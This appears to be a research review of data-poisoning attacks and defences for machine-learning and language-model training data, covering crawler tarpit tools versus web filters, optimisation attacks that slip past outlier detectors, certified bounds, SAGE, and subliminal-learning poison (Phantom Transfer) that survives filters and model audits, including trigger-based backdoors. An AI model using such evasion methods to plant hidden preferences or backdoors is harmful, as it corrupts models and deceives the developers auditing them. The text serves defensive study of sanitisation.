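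Skipping extraction can also distort a test of a single filter. A perplexity filter, which rejects unpredictable text, accepted 68.1% of the book-based Nepenthes pages with their HTML tags but 1.2% without them. Tags are very predictable, so they made the pages look like ordinary writing to the filter. A red team that tests a single filter has to give it text in the same form as the pipeline would.

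None of the four pipelines uses a perplexity filter. Adding one might stop Nepenthes, but it would not work against Poison Fountain, whose text was more predictable than documents from FineWeb, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42.

### High scores from the quality classifiers

Quality classifiers might notice more than fixed rules on symbols or length. The researchers gave them the tool output directly, without the earlier steps.

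DCLM-baseline's classifier scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its cut-off, compared with 11.2% of the real English pages from the raw crawl. The Gopher rule had already removed the faulty text, but without that rule the classifier would have kept a much larger share of it than of the ordinary web pages.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores educational value, gave Poison Fountain's text an average of 1.21 and FineWeb documents an average of 1.14. The difference is small, and averages don't show how many documents would clear the cut-off. Poison Fountain's text probably scored higher because it is written as documentation, which explains things in an orderly way whether or not the explanation is right.

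The DCLM-baseline classifier put 89.7% of Iocaine's pages above the cut-off, although they contain no article. None of them reached the classifier in the full pipeline, because the language check removed 93.9% and the Gopher rules removed the rest, so testing the whole pipeline wouldn't reveal the classifier's weakness. A developer who relaxed those two steps to recover good documents, relying on the classifier to remove bad ones, would let most of Iocaine's pages in.

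### Poisoned and clean versions of the same records

The experiments so far compare different documents. The researchers also ran a paired test, in which each poisoned record went through the same filters as its clean original. The data came from three poisoning attacks that other groups had published and shown to work on models. In the table, a negative number means fewer poisoned records survived than clean ones.

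| Attack | Intended effect | Pairs | Single filters run in sequence | Range over the pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored reviews | A classifier misjudges film reviews that contain a trigger | 445 | −3.4 points | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | A programming assistant suggests insecure code | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | A chatbot obeys harmful requests that contain a trigger | 2,000 | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

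The largest difference in the table was 6.4 points, with poisoned records accepted more often than clean ones. Adding text to a short record helps it pass the length rules. In SUDO, the attacker replaces brief refusals with fluent answers, which look more like good training text. The Gopher rules on their own accepted poisoned TrojanPuzzle records 8.3 to 10.0 points more often than clean ones, a larger difference than any in the table.

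Only the perplexity filter removed any of the backdoored reviews, because the trigger was a rare word. The pipelines don't include that filter, and they treated the two versions identically.

A difference of zero doesn't prove that the poisoned reviews got through, because a pipeline may have deleted both versions for being too short. The rates are also net figures, so a filter could remove some poisoned records and an equal number of their clean partners without changing the net rate. Most of these records belong in fine-tuning sets, which developers don't normally put through a web pipeline. The test is still the study's best evidence that the filters don't respond to poison, because the two versions are otherwise almost identical.

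### What had already reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

The researchers then looked for tool output in real archives. They identified eight web addresses that people had publicly named as serving it, and downloaded every page Common Crawl had stored from them between January and June 2026. Three of the addresses had tool output in the archive.

| Source | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
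| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| The blogger's tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The tools' developers run all three sites, so the figures don't show how often output from other websites that use the tools reaches the archive. The total also leaves out 4,353 distinct documents that Common Crawl holds from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. The researchers excluded these because nobody had named the two sites in the posts they studied.

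Results for the archived samples were similar to those for the generated ones. The StarCoder2 pipeline kept all ten archived Poison Fountain programs, and the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages.

A page captured by Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a training set. The version of FineWeb that the researchers searched covers crawls up to June 2025, six months before Poison Fountain appeared, so only Nepenthes pages could have reached it. They scanned the more than 443 million FineWeb documents produced from two crawls and found one of the 36 Nepenthes pages that those crawls had captured. Its capture time matched the Common Crawl record to the second. In the page, a phrase about the Red Sox playing the Dutch runs straight into one about the population of Las Vegas, yet FineWeb's language filter classified the text as English with 98.5% confidence.

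The 3.0% survival rate likewise predicts one page for 36 captures, so the rebuilt pipeline gives believable estimates, at least for this tool.

### Whether any of it would damage a model

The 564 documents in Common Crawl aren't comparable to the 250 that installed a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, because those 250 all taught the same response to the same trigger. In the 2,000 Poison Fountain responses, no defect that the audit confirmed appeared more than once. A model trained on many different mistakes has no single false belief to learn. It might become slightly worse at programming in general, or the correct examples might outweigh the errors. The CISPA researchers didn't train a model on the material, so their study doesn't show what effect it would have.

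People who discuss these tools online disagree about the filters. Of 43 threads with testable claims about the tools' output, 11 said it gets past the filters and 16 expected the filters to remove it. Both groups are partly right, since the code passes and most tarpit text doesn't. However, the pipelines that remove the text do so mainly because of its layout.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argued in August 2026 that companies filter and review their data, which makes commercial systems much harder to poison than activists suggest. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it knew of efforts to disrupt crawlers and designed its systems to withstand them. Neither TechRadar nor OpenAI gave a miss rate. All four public pipelines have several filters, and their results show that having filters is weak evidence of protection. A company may well have better checks,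 but it would need to test them on faulty text and code to know.

The computer scientist Jürgen Geuter told Ars Technica that he sees the tarpit Nepenthes as "more of a sociopolitical statement" than a technical solution.

### Checking correctness or source instead of form

The researchers recommend that developers verify factual claims, the APIs a program imports and how the program behaves. This proved hard to automate in their own trials, in which they gave six language models the same instructions as the human readers and asked them to label the 322 audited documents. The best model, Kimi K2, had an agreement score of 0.57 with the human labels, compared with 0.92 among the humans. Its published scores imply that it missed about a fifth of the defective documents and wrongly flagged a similar share of the sound ones.

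GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, flagged 64.6% of documents as defective, close to the true rate of 68.0%, but it often flagged the wrong ones. A team that compared only the two rates would overrate it as a detector. The six models tested did worst on broken logic and misused APIs, which a reader can usually spot only by following the whole document. None of the six was a top model from a leading US company, so stronger models may do better, at a higher price per document.

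Developers can't search for known faults either. Because Poison Fountain never repeats an error, searching for a phrase from one bad document finds only that document, and removing duplicates has almost no effect on the rest. The passages that do recur are genuine, such as licence notices and real function names. The researchers also tried flagging any identifier (a name used in code) that was missing from a reference list built from half of The Stack. This check wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine identifiers in the other half.

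Checking the source requires far less computing. All three sites with output in Common Crawl had been named in public posts, so an AI developer who collected such posts into a blocklist could have excluded all 564 documents without reading them. This works for sites run by the tools' developers, but when another website forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain, the faulty text appears under that website's own address, next to its genuine pages. A blocklist will miss it unless the owner has disclosed the forwarding.

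## Outlier detectors attacked by someone who knows them

Outlier detection, an older approach to sanitisation, compares each record with the rest of the dataset. Unlike a blocklist or a text filter, it doesn't require the developer to decide beforehand what bad data looks like. It assumes that bad records lie far from good ones, so the defender scores every record by how unusual it is and deletes those with the highest scores. The assumption is plausible, because a planted record that closely resembled the good data would hardly change what a model learns.

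Most of the research concerns small classifiers for emails, film reviews or images. These are much simpler than language models, so researchers can sometimes calculate how much damage the best possible attack would do.

### How the detectors score a record

A detector takes each record as a list of numbers, x, that gives the coordinates of a point. For an email, the numbers can be the counts of each word in a fixed vocabulary. Each record also has a label, y, such as "spam" or "not spam".

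Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe the general method in four steps:

1. Fit the detector to the whole dataset, for example by computing the centre of each class.
2. Give every record a score, s(x, y).
3. Remove the records whose score exceeds a threshold τ. The defender usually sets τ to discard a fixed share of each class, such as 5%.
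4. Train the model on the rest.

The five detectors tested differ only in how they score a record. In the table, μ is the centre (average) of the record's own class, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two classes.

| Detector | Score | A high score means that |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | ‖x − μ‖ | the record is far from the centre of its class |
| Slab | absolute value of (μ₁ − μ₂) · (x − μ) | the record is far from its centre along the line joining the two centres |
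| Nearest neighbour | distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5 | few other records are close by |
| Loss | ℓ(θ; x, y) | a model θ trained on all the data predicts the record's label badly |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | length of the part of x outside the data's main directions | the record varies in ways that most of the data does not |

For the linear classifiers in these experiments, with labels y of +1 or −1, the loss is max(0, 1 − y θ · x). It is zero when the prediction is correct by a margin of at least 1, and it grows as the prediction gets worse.

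The weakness is in the first step. Not knowing which records are bad, the defender bases the standard for judging records partly on the attacker's own.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a class has eight good records, one at each point whose coordinates are −1, 0 or 1, except (0, 0). Their centre is (0, 0). The detector computes the centre of all the records it receives and removes any that are more than 3 units from it. An attacker wants to get records at (4, 0) past the detector.

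| Records planted at (4, 0) | Centre of all the records | Distance from planted records to centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.44, 0) | 3.56 | Removed |
| 2 | (0.80, 0) | 3.20 | Removed |
| 3 | (1.09, 0) | 2.91 | Kept |

Three planted records move the centre far enough for all three to pass. The good records also pass, because they are at most 2.3 units from the new centre, so the detector removes nothing.

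In general, if the attacker adds ε planted records for each good one, all at distance d from the good centre, the planted records end up d/(1 + ε) from the new centre. They pass a cut-off distance of r if d is at most (1 + ε)r. Here ε is 3/8, so the attacker can place records 4.125 units from the good centre instead of 3. With ε at 3%, the attacker gains only 3% in distance, so an attacker needs a large share of the data to move the centre much.

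A nearest-neighbour detector does worse on the same points. If it scores each record by the distance to its second-nearest neighbour, every good record scores 1. The three planted records are in the same place, so each scores 0 and looks more normal than any good record.

If a red team tested seeded records one at a time, the centre detector would catch every one. The team has to insert the records together and refit the detector on data that includes them.

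### Spam and film reviews with 3% poisoned data

Koh and colleagues attacked all five detectors on four classification tasks. The attacker could plant records equal to 3% of the clean training data. Each detector deleted 5% of each class, so the defender removed more records than the attacker added. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary.

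| Dataset | Task | Clean training records | Test error, clean data | Test error, 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | Dog or fish | 1,800 | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 0.7% | Little change |

The researchers ran the detectors one at a time, and the last column gives the error under whichever detector protected the model best. On Enron, about 124 planted emails were enough to raise the spam filter's error to 24%. That is not much better than having no filter, which would give an error of about 30% because roughly 30% of the Enron emails are spam.

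None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past the detectors, because the attacks' designers had not accounted for detectors. A red team that used only those attacks would have approved all five detectors.

The new attacks place planted records close together to evade nearest-neighbour, SVD and loss detectors, which are sensitive to small groups of points. Clustering also makes the model more likely to fit the planted records, which lowers their loss. The distance-to-centre and slab detectors are less sensitive, and 3% of the data barely moves the centres. Against these, the attacker keeps each planted record just within the threshold and relies on many records shifting the model in the same direction.

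An attacker loses little by clustering the injected records. Koh and colleagues prove that, for this type of classifier, copies of just two distinct records, one per class, can produce any model that a more scattered set of the same size could. The proof assumes that the region the detector accepts stays fixed and has no dents or holes. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't stop the attack, since the records only need to be close together.

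### The attacker's problem as constrained optimisation

Writing C for the clean records and P for the planted ones, the attacker's problem is to choose P so as to

maximise L(θ̂; test data)

subject to three conditions:

- |P| = ε|C|, so the attacker has a limited number of records.
- s(x, y) < τ for every planted record, so each one passes the detector.
- θ̂ is the model that minimises the loss on C and P together, because that is how the defender trains.

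The attacker therefore treats the detector's rule as a constraint and searches for the positions where planted records do the most damage without being flagged.

An exact solution is impractical because every change to P changes the trained model, so Koh and colleagues developed three approximations. The slowest took 286 minutes to raise the Enron error to 17%, and the fastest took 27 seconds on two processor cores, so a lack of computing power would not have stopped an attacker at this scale.

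The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the test data and the training method, far more than a stranger posting comments would know. Attacks built on wrong assumptions about the defender's training algorithm or loss function still worked against four of the detectors, but the loss detector greatly reduced the damage. That detector's scores depend on the trained model, so an attacker who guesses the model wrong also misjudges which records will pass.

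The planted emails were lists of word counts that did not have to correspond to any readable text, and the attacker chose their labels. A person might have noticed something wrong with them. To attack a web pipeline, an attacker would have to write real text with the required properties, which is harder.

Outlier detection also did poorly with neural networks. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes an attack that poisoned 2,000 of an image classifier's 50,000 training images. An outlier detector discarded 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned. Deleting 500 at random from the same group would be expected to remove 200 poisoned images. The detector missed 88% of the poisoned images.

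### A guarantee against every attack of a given size

A test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given share of records. For n clean records and any fixed model θ, the limit is

(1/n) L(θ; C) + ε × (the largest loss ℓ(θ; x, y) of any record the detector would accept)

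The first term is the model's average loss on the clean data. The second is the planted records' contribution to the loss if every one is as harmful as the detector allows. The defender's training minimises the total loss on clean and planted records, so the trained model's total can't be higher than the total for θ. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean records alone can't be higher than that either. The researchers search for the θ that gives the lowest limit.

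The first analysis assumed an ideal detector that knows the true centre of each class and combines the distance-to-centre and slab rules. Even with 30% poison, the guarantee capped the error at 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, and none of the attacks tried raised it above 4%. But on IMDB, an attack with only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% against the same detector. The IMDB reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, which gives an attacker plenty of room to craft poison that stays within the detector's threshold.

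A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may be poisoned. Both image datasets were still safe with up to 5% poison, but at 30%, an attack raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40%. As in the worked example, the planted records moved a class centre. The move also rotated the line between the two centres, so the slab detector measured distance in the wrong direction.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

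- The model's loss on its training data is close to its loss on new data, which requires a large enough dataset and a suitably constrained model.
- Deleting outliers from the clean data hardly changes the model.
- The loss is convex, meaning that training can't get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. This excludes neural networks, and therefore language models.
- Whoever calculates the limit has the clean data.

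Because of the last condition, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using the method at the design stage to compare defences on known datasets. The method can't certify a dataset that may already contain poison.

### When the trusted reference set is poisoned

An attacker can't move the centre if the defender computes it from trusted data. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses distance-to-centre and slab detectors built from a clean starting set that the attacker can't alter. Other defences train a model on a trusted set with and without each new record, and reject the record if adding it changes the model too much.

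The IMDB attack shows that even perfect knowledge of the centres may not be enough. In practice, the trusted set may also contain poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) states that five representative defences collapse even when less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned. It cites *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), whose abstract gives the same figure. That paper's detailed results, all for image classifiers, are less uniform.

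| Defence | Poisoned images in the reference set | Measure | Clean reference set | Poisoned reference set | No defence or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 (1%) | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | Accuracy in ranking poisoned models above clean ones | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | Attack success (lower is better) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
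| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | Attack success (lower is better) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 (20%) | Accuracy of the trained model | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

Only I-BAU had less than 1% poison in its reference set. The frequency detector and MW-Net had reference sets of only 100 images, so a single poisoned image made up 1%. MW-Net did not collapse with a fifth of its reference set poisoned. It lost about nine points of accuracy and still did much better than no defence. The results support the narrower claim that contamination of about 1% badly damaged three of the five defences.

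That is still a serious weakness, because a defender without a trusted source may have to choose the reference set from the suspect data. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random sample of 100 records has a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned record. A sample of 1,000 would include ten on average, more than the eight that disabled I-BAU.

Human inspection doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting images with false labels but did little better than chance when an attacker had slightly altered the image and left the label correct. According to Han and colleagues, the 48 professional annotators in that study missed more than 86% of the altered images.

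Automated selection of clean reference data sometimes did worse than random sampling. For one backdoor attack, a random sample was 90% clean, but one automated method selected only poisoned images. It chose the images closest to a class centre, which it estimated using a model trained on the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues' own method, META-SIFT, searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other. They report that it selected entirely clean reference sets under a wide range of attacks.

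### SAGE and its 22 verified images

Han and colleagues propose using a much smaller reference set that includes known poisoned examples. In their standard test on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes, the defender has 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two confirmed poisoned ones.

SAGE first trains a neural network on a separate image dataset to place similar images close together. It then compares every image in the suspect dataset with the 22 verified ones. The poison score of image i is a weighted average,

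ĝᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gⱼ

where gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for more similar images. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. Because there are ten times as many clean references as poisoned ones, an image has to give the poisoned references ten times the average weight of the clean ones to reach that score.

The researchers planted 500 poisoned images using three attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen picture. On average, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of them, a miss rate of 4% or less. It also removed between 270 and 510 clean images, a false-positive rate of 1% or less. SAGE removed about eight to ten times as many clean images when the clean references were a random sample instead of an equal number from each class.

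Attack success fell to between 0% and 5%, but this is weaker evidence than the number of poisoned images found. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The undefended models may also be a poor baseline. In one setting, a rival defence removed only 205 images, 19 of them poisoned, yet attack success fell from 75% to 10% and accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. Removing 0.4% of the images should hardly affect accuracy, so the models trained after filtering may have been trained with different settings from the undefended ones.

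SAGE did less well in other tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. Another defense reduced the rates further on all four, but its models' accuracy on ordinary images fell to about 50%.

The figure of 22 also understates the work, because someone must first find the two poisoned images. With 1% of the images poisoned, an inspector who recognised every poisoned image would need to check about 200 images on average to find two. One who missed 86% of them, like the annotators in the earlier study, would need to check about 1,400. Han and colleagues assume a forensic expert, who may do better.

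The researchers didn't test SAGE with a poisoned image wrongly verified as clean, although one such mistake would contaminate 5% of its clean references. They also didn't test it against an attacker who knows the method. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, so that the two confirmed ones would be less useful for finding the rest, though each image might then do less damage. All the tests used images, and the researchers say other kinds of data would need separate evaluation. That would include the text used to fine-tune language models.

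## Fine-tuning data that survives filters told what to look for

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing exactly how an attack works gives defenders a large advantage in filtering text used to fine-tune language models. Some of the filters received a full description of the attack and its target. The poison consists of ordinary short answers from a model instructed to favour some person, country or religion. The researchers removed every answer in which they could detect a reference to that subject.

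Most of the remaining answers look like any others. Asked for the capital of Spain, a model with instructions to love Catholicism wrote "Madrid."

### Subliminal learning

The attack builds on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues first showed in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a teacher model that gets a hidden instruction, such as to love cats, and then responds to unrelated requests, for example by continuing a series of numbers. A student model trains on those requests and responses without seeing the instruction. When later asked about animals, the student often prefers cats too.

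*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation. A hidden instruction slightly changes which word or number the teacher picks next. As the student learns to imitate those choices, it acquires an internal direction that affects it much as the instruction affected the teacher, including when the subject is animals. The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start as the same model, so an attacker would have to know which model a developer planned to train.

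Draganov and colleagues replaced the number series with answers to general requests, and the preference then passed between unrelated models. They suspect that models pick up similar associations between wording and subjects in pretraining, but they haven't identified the features responsible. When they used steering instead of an instruction to push the teacher towards a subject, and filtered nothing out, the answers openly praised the subject but affected students much less, which is hard to explain.

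### How the researchers made and measured the poison

The requests came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The teacher was either the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each request asked for an answer in as few words as possible, and a hidden instruction told the teacher to love one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers also made a clean dataset from the same requests without the hidden instruction, so each poisoned answer has a clean counterpart.

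The researchers then removed visible traces in two steps. First, they used about 100 search patterns for each subject to catch words such as "Parliament" and "sterling". Next, GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated every record three times for favourable sentiment, and they dropped any record with a rating above zero.

The researchers trained four student models on the resulting data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and Ai2's OLMo 2. They asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "name your favourite president" and counted how often it named the target. They also asked for its least favourite, to check that it wasn't simply mentioning the target more often.

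Students trained on Gemma's poisoned answers named the target 51% of the time on average, while students trained on clean answers almost never did. With GPT-4.1's poisoned answers, the average was 37%. GPT-4.1's Stalin datasets had almost no effect, perhaps because the model resisted the instruction to admire him.

### Basic filters and oracle filters

A basic filter is given only the warning that somebody may have poisoned the data, while an oracle filter is also given the method and the target. Real defenders rarely have that much information, and if an oracle filter fails, the same filter with less information is unlikely to succeed.

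| Defence | Basic version | Oracle version |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Removes records with words that are unusually common compared with the original Alpaca answers | Compares the words with those in the clean dataset |
| Language-model judge | Looks for suspicious themes in 1,000 records, then removes every record that matches them | Works from a description of the attack and its target |
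| Paraphrasing | GPT-5.1-mini rewrites every answer | None |
| Random removal | Deletes 10% of records | None |

A filter has to do better than a control that deletes records at random, because shrinking the dataset might by itself weaken the poison.

The researchers also tried five other detectors on some of the datasets. Four turn each record into a list of numbers and look for unusual records or groups, much like the outlier detectors that Koh and colleagues attacked. The fifth is a classifier trained on labelled examples of the actual poison.

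### What the filters caught

The table shows the percentage of records each filter flagged in the datasets Gemma wrote. Every record in the four datasets named after a target is poisoned, so a perfect filter would flag 100% of them. The clean answers contain no poisoned records, so every flag there is a false positive.

| Filter | Clean answers | United Kingdom | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
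| Word frequency, basic | 3.6% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Word frequency, oracle | Not given | 5.4% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Judge, basic | 7.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Judge, oracle | Not given | 5.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |

Every filter caught less than 6% of the poisoned answers. The basic word filter flagged poisoned answers only slightly more often than clean ones, and it reacted to irrelevant features such as code formatting. The basic judge flagged a larger share of the clean dataset than of any poisoned dataset.

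The oracle judge did catch some real traces. From the British dataset, it removed an answer that listed tea and rain as two liquids and another that spelled "optimisation" with an "s". But it also removed a prediction of sunny weather in Los Angeles from the Reagan dataset. Without its false-positive rate on clean short answers, there is no way to tell how many of its flags were real detections.

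The judge did poorly partly because of how the test was designed. While making the poison, the researchers used GPT-5.1-mini to reject everything it could recognise, and they then used the same model as the judge. A real attacker could do this too, so the test fairly represents an adaptive attacker, but it is weaker evidence about a judge that the attacker hadn't used. A red team could repeat the test with a different model and with human readers, whom Draganov and colleagues did not formally test.

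The filters did work on some other datasets. Both basic filters caught every record in a more conventional backdoor dataset, where a rare trigger word made the poison easy to spot. The oracle judge also caught all the poison in two datasets meant to change a model's character through seemingly harmless facts, with almost no false positives. The oracle word filter caught all the poison in one of those two datasets and none in the other.

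In another test, the researchers rebuilt two attacks that hide the answer to a multiple-choice question in innocent wording. Given the key to the code, a judge based on the larger GPT-5 removed all 1,035 coded records in each dataset and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. This was easier than detecting a fondness for Britain, because the judge had a short list of exact phrases to look for, and no such list exists for that fondness.

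### What was left after filtering

The researchers retrained all four students on the filtered versions of Gemma's datasets. Each figure below is an average of 16 runs.

| Treatment of the data | Target named as favourite |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 53% |
| Judge, oracle | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% |

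Single runs vary a lot. Deleting a random tenth of the records shouldn't strengthen the poison, but it was followed by a rise in OLMo 2's preference for Stalin from 2% to 35%. Most of the differences in the table are therefore too small to interpret.

Paraphrasing is the exception: it gave a lower figure than random removal in 15 of 16 cases and reduced the average by about a third. These reductions are larger than "marginal", as Draganov and colleagues describe them, but a model that names the target in 36% of its answers is still strongly affected.

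The published examples suggest why some of the preference survives. One answer lists ice, bin liners and extension cords as things people forget for a party. The paraphrase replaces the British term "bin liners" with "trash bags" but keeps the same three items. If the teacher's preference influenced which items it chose, rewording them won't remove that influence. Many of the Alpaca answers are also just a word or a number, which leaves little to rewrite. Most of the planted claims that Graf and colleagues tested survived paraphrasing too.

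Paraphrasing can introduce poison as well as weaken it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase text without changing the meaning. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference spread even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. A developer who sanitises data by paraphrasing therefore has to trust the paraphrasing model and know what instructions it receives.

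Of the five other detectors, the four that looked for unusual records did no better overall than random removal. The trained classifier did better. It classified answers as clean or as belonging to one of the four poisoned datasets, and according to the appendix it was right about 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4.1 Mini named Stalin 59% of the time after random removal but never after the classifier filtered the data. The classifier also reduced the model's preference for Catholicism from 66% to 34% and for Reagan from 78% to 56%, but the figure for the United Kingdom was 36% with either method.

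Some individual records therefore contain a detectable trace, and the Stalin result is an exception to the claim that no filter removes the poison. But the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples of the same poison, and a defender would almost never have such examples.

### Audits of the trained models

A developer can also examine the model after training. Draganov and colleagues first audited the students trained to favour Reagan, using three methods.

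The first was Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a judge scores the conversation. The poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 with the standard prompts, on a ten-point scale of how much attention the behaviour needs. An unpoisoned Gemma 3 scored 6.4, so Petri hardly distinguished the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one.

Asking each model directly about its favourite thing and its loyalties worked better. GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong, and it answered yes in every trial for all four poisoned models and in 30% of trials for the unpoisoned one. It identified the problem as biased sentiment much less often, in 0% to 60% of trials depending on the model. The third method, starting a sentence about loyalty and letting the model finish it, gave mixed results.

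The paper describes the comparison model only as an unpoisoned Gemma 3. If that model wasn't also trained on very short answers, the other models' abrupt style may have partly influenced the judge's assessments, though the judge was instructed to ignore such things. A student trained on the clean dataset would be a better control.

The audits failed on a second version of the attack, a backdoor that made the students favour Catholicism mainly when a request mentioned Reagan. Under direct questioning, GPT-5 found something wrong in 80% of trials for the backdoored Gemma 3, but in only 0% to 20% for the other three backdoored students, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. It never identified the backdoor from the answers, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to ask a question that includes it.

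An ordinary benchmark might have made a developer suspicious of the data. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, after training on Gemma's clean short answers, but between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned ones. Gemma 3 scored 43% with clean data and between 9% and 27% with poisoned data. The poisoned answers may simply have been less accurate. The gap was smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, and a developer without the clean dataset for comparison might blame the drop on training for brevity. Even so, an unexplained fall in general ability is a reason to check the data again.

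Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the model's internals, for instance by comparing its activity before and after fine-tuning, but they didn't test any such audits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that finds and prevents subliminal learning without reducing performance on the intended task. Its experiments used animal preferences, so the method would need a separate test on Phantom Transfer.

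### A dataset with no clean records

Every record in the main experiments was poisoned, so deleting records couldn't lower the poisoned share. A filter that removed 90% of a 52,000-record dataset would leave 5,200 records, all poisoned. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned records with open-ended requests, and no clean ones, was enough to make Gemma 3 name Catholicism more than half the time.

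The design especially disadvantaged the four detectors that look for unusual records, because they depend on a clean majority and these datasets had none. Their failure here doesn't show how well they would work if 5% of the records were poisoned.

The judge's low catch rate is stronger evidence. If half of a dataset were poisoned and the oracle judge caught 5.8% of the poison, its best result, with no false positives, the poisoned share would fall only from 50% to 48.5%. For the backdoor, half the records were in fact clean, and neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing stopped the backdoor.

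It is much less clear how little poison would be enough. The researchers mixed poisoned answers with clean ones and found that the effect depended on the share that was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked about as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors depended on the number of poisoned records rather than the share. The two experiments planted different behaviours. They also used different dataset sizes, as the mixing experiment compared only datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 records, while Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

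Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as "tell me a story", transferred the preference much better than those to factual questions. Poisoned answers to factual questions still helped when the researchers added them to the open-ended ones.

An attacker can't count on planting a chosen preference. The researchers tried to plant a preference for each of 30 public figures in three sizes of Gemma 3. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, only 11 of the 30 gained ten percentage points or more. Neil Armstrong gained 54 points and Pablo Picasso none. The result also depends on which model is trained. After training on the same Reagan dataset, Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time, but Gemma 4 did so only 6% of the time.

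The measured harm was also modest. Nobody tested whether a model that names Reagan as its favourite president would also give slanted advice on tax policy. In a further experiment, the same method made a small model claim to be conscious in 56% of its answers, compared with 16% after clean training. This result also concerns only how a model answers questions about itself, not how it does its work.

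### Two tests with 1% or 2% poison

Two smaller tests used datasets that were mostly clean, and their filters did little better.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a company that fine-tunes a model on maths problems contributed by its users. An attacker who wants to recover other users' problems contributes some of their own, along with extra exchanges in which a request for a problem on some topic is answered with one of the attacker's problems. This makes the fine-tuned model more likely to answer such requests with other users' problems. With 100 poisoned records among 5,140, the share of other users' problems that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4% for one model.

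The researchers ran three outlier detectors for text, each on the requests, the answers and both together, plus a language-model judge. Five of these ten settings found no poison. (This is "most" in the paper's text but half in its results table.) The best setting, a detector run only on the answers, found 39% of the poisoned texts, and 37% of its flags were correct. The judge found 4%, and fewer than one in 50 of its flags were correct.

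The researchers removed duplicate texts before running one detector, and the published rates imply that only about five distinct poisoned requests remained. The detector found two of them and raised about 100 false alarms, so its 40% detection rate is misleading.

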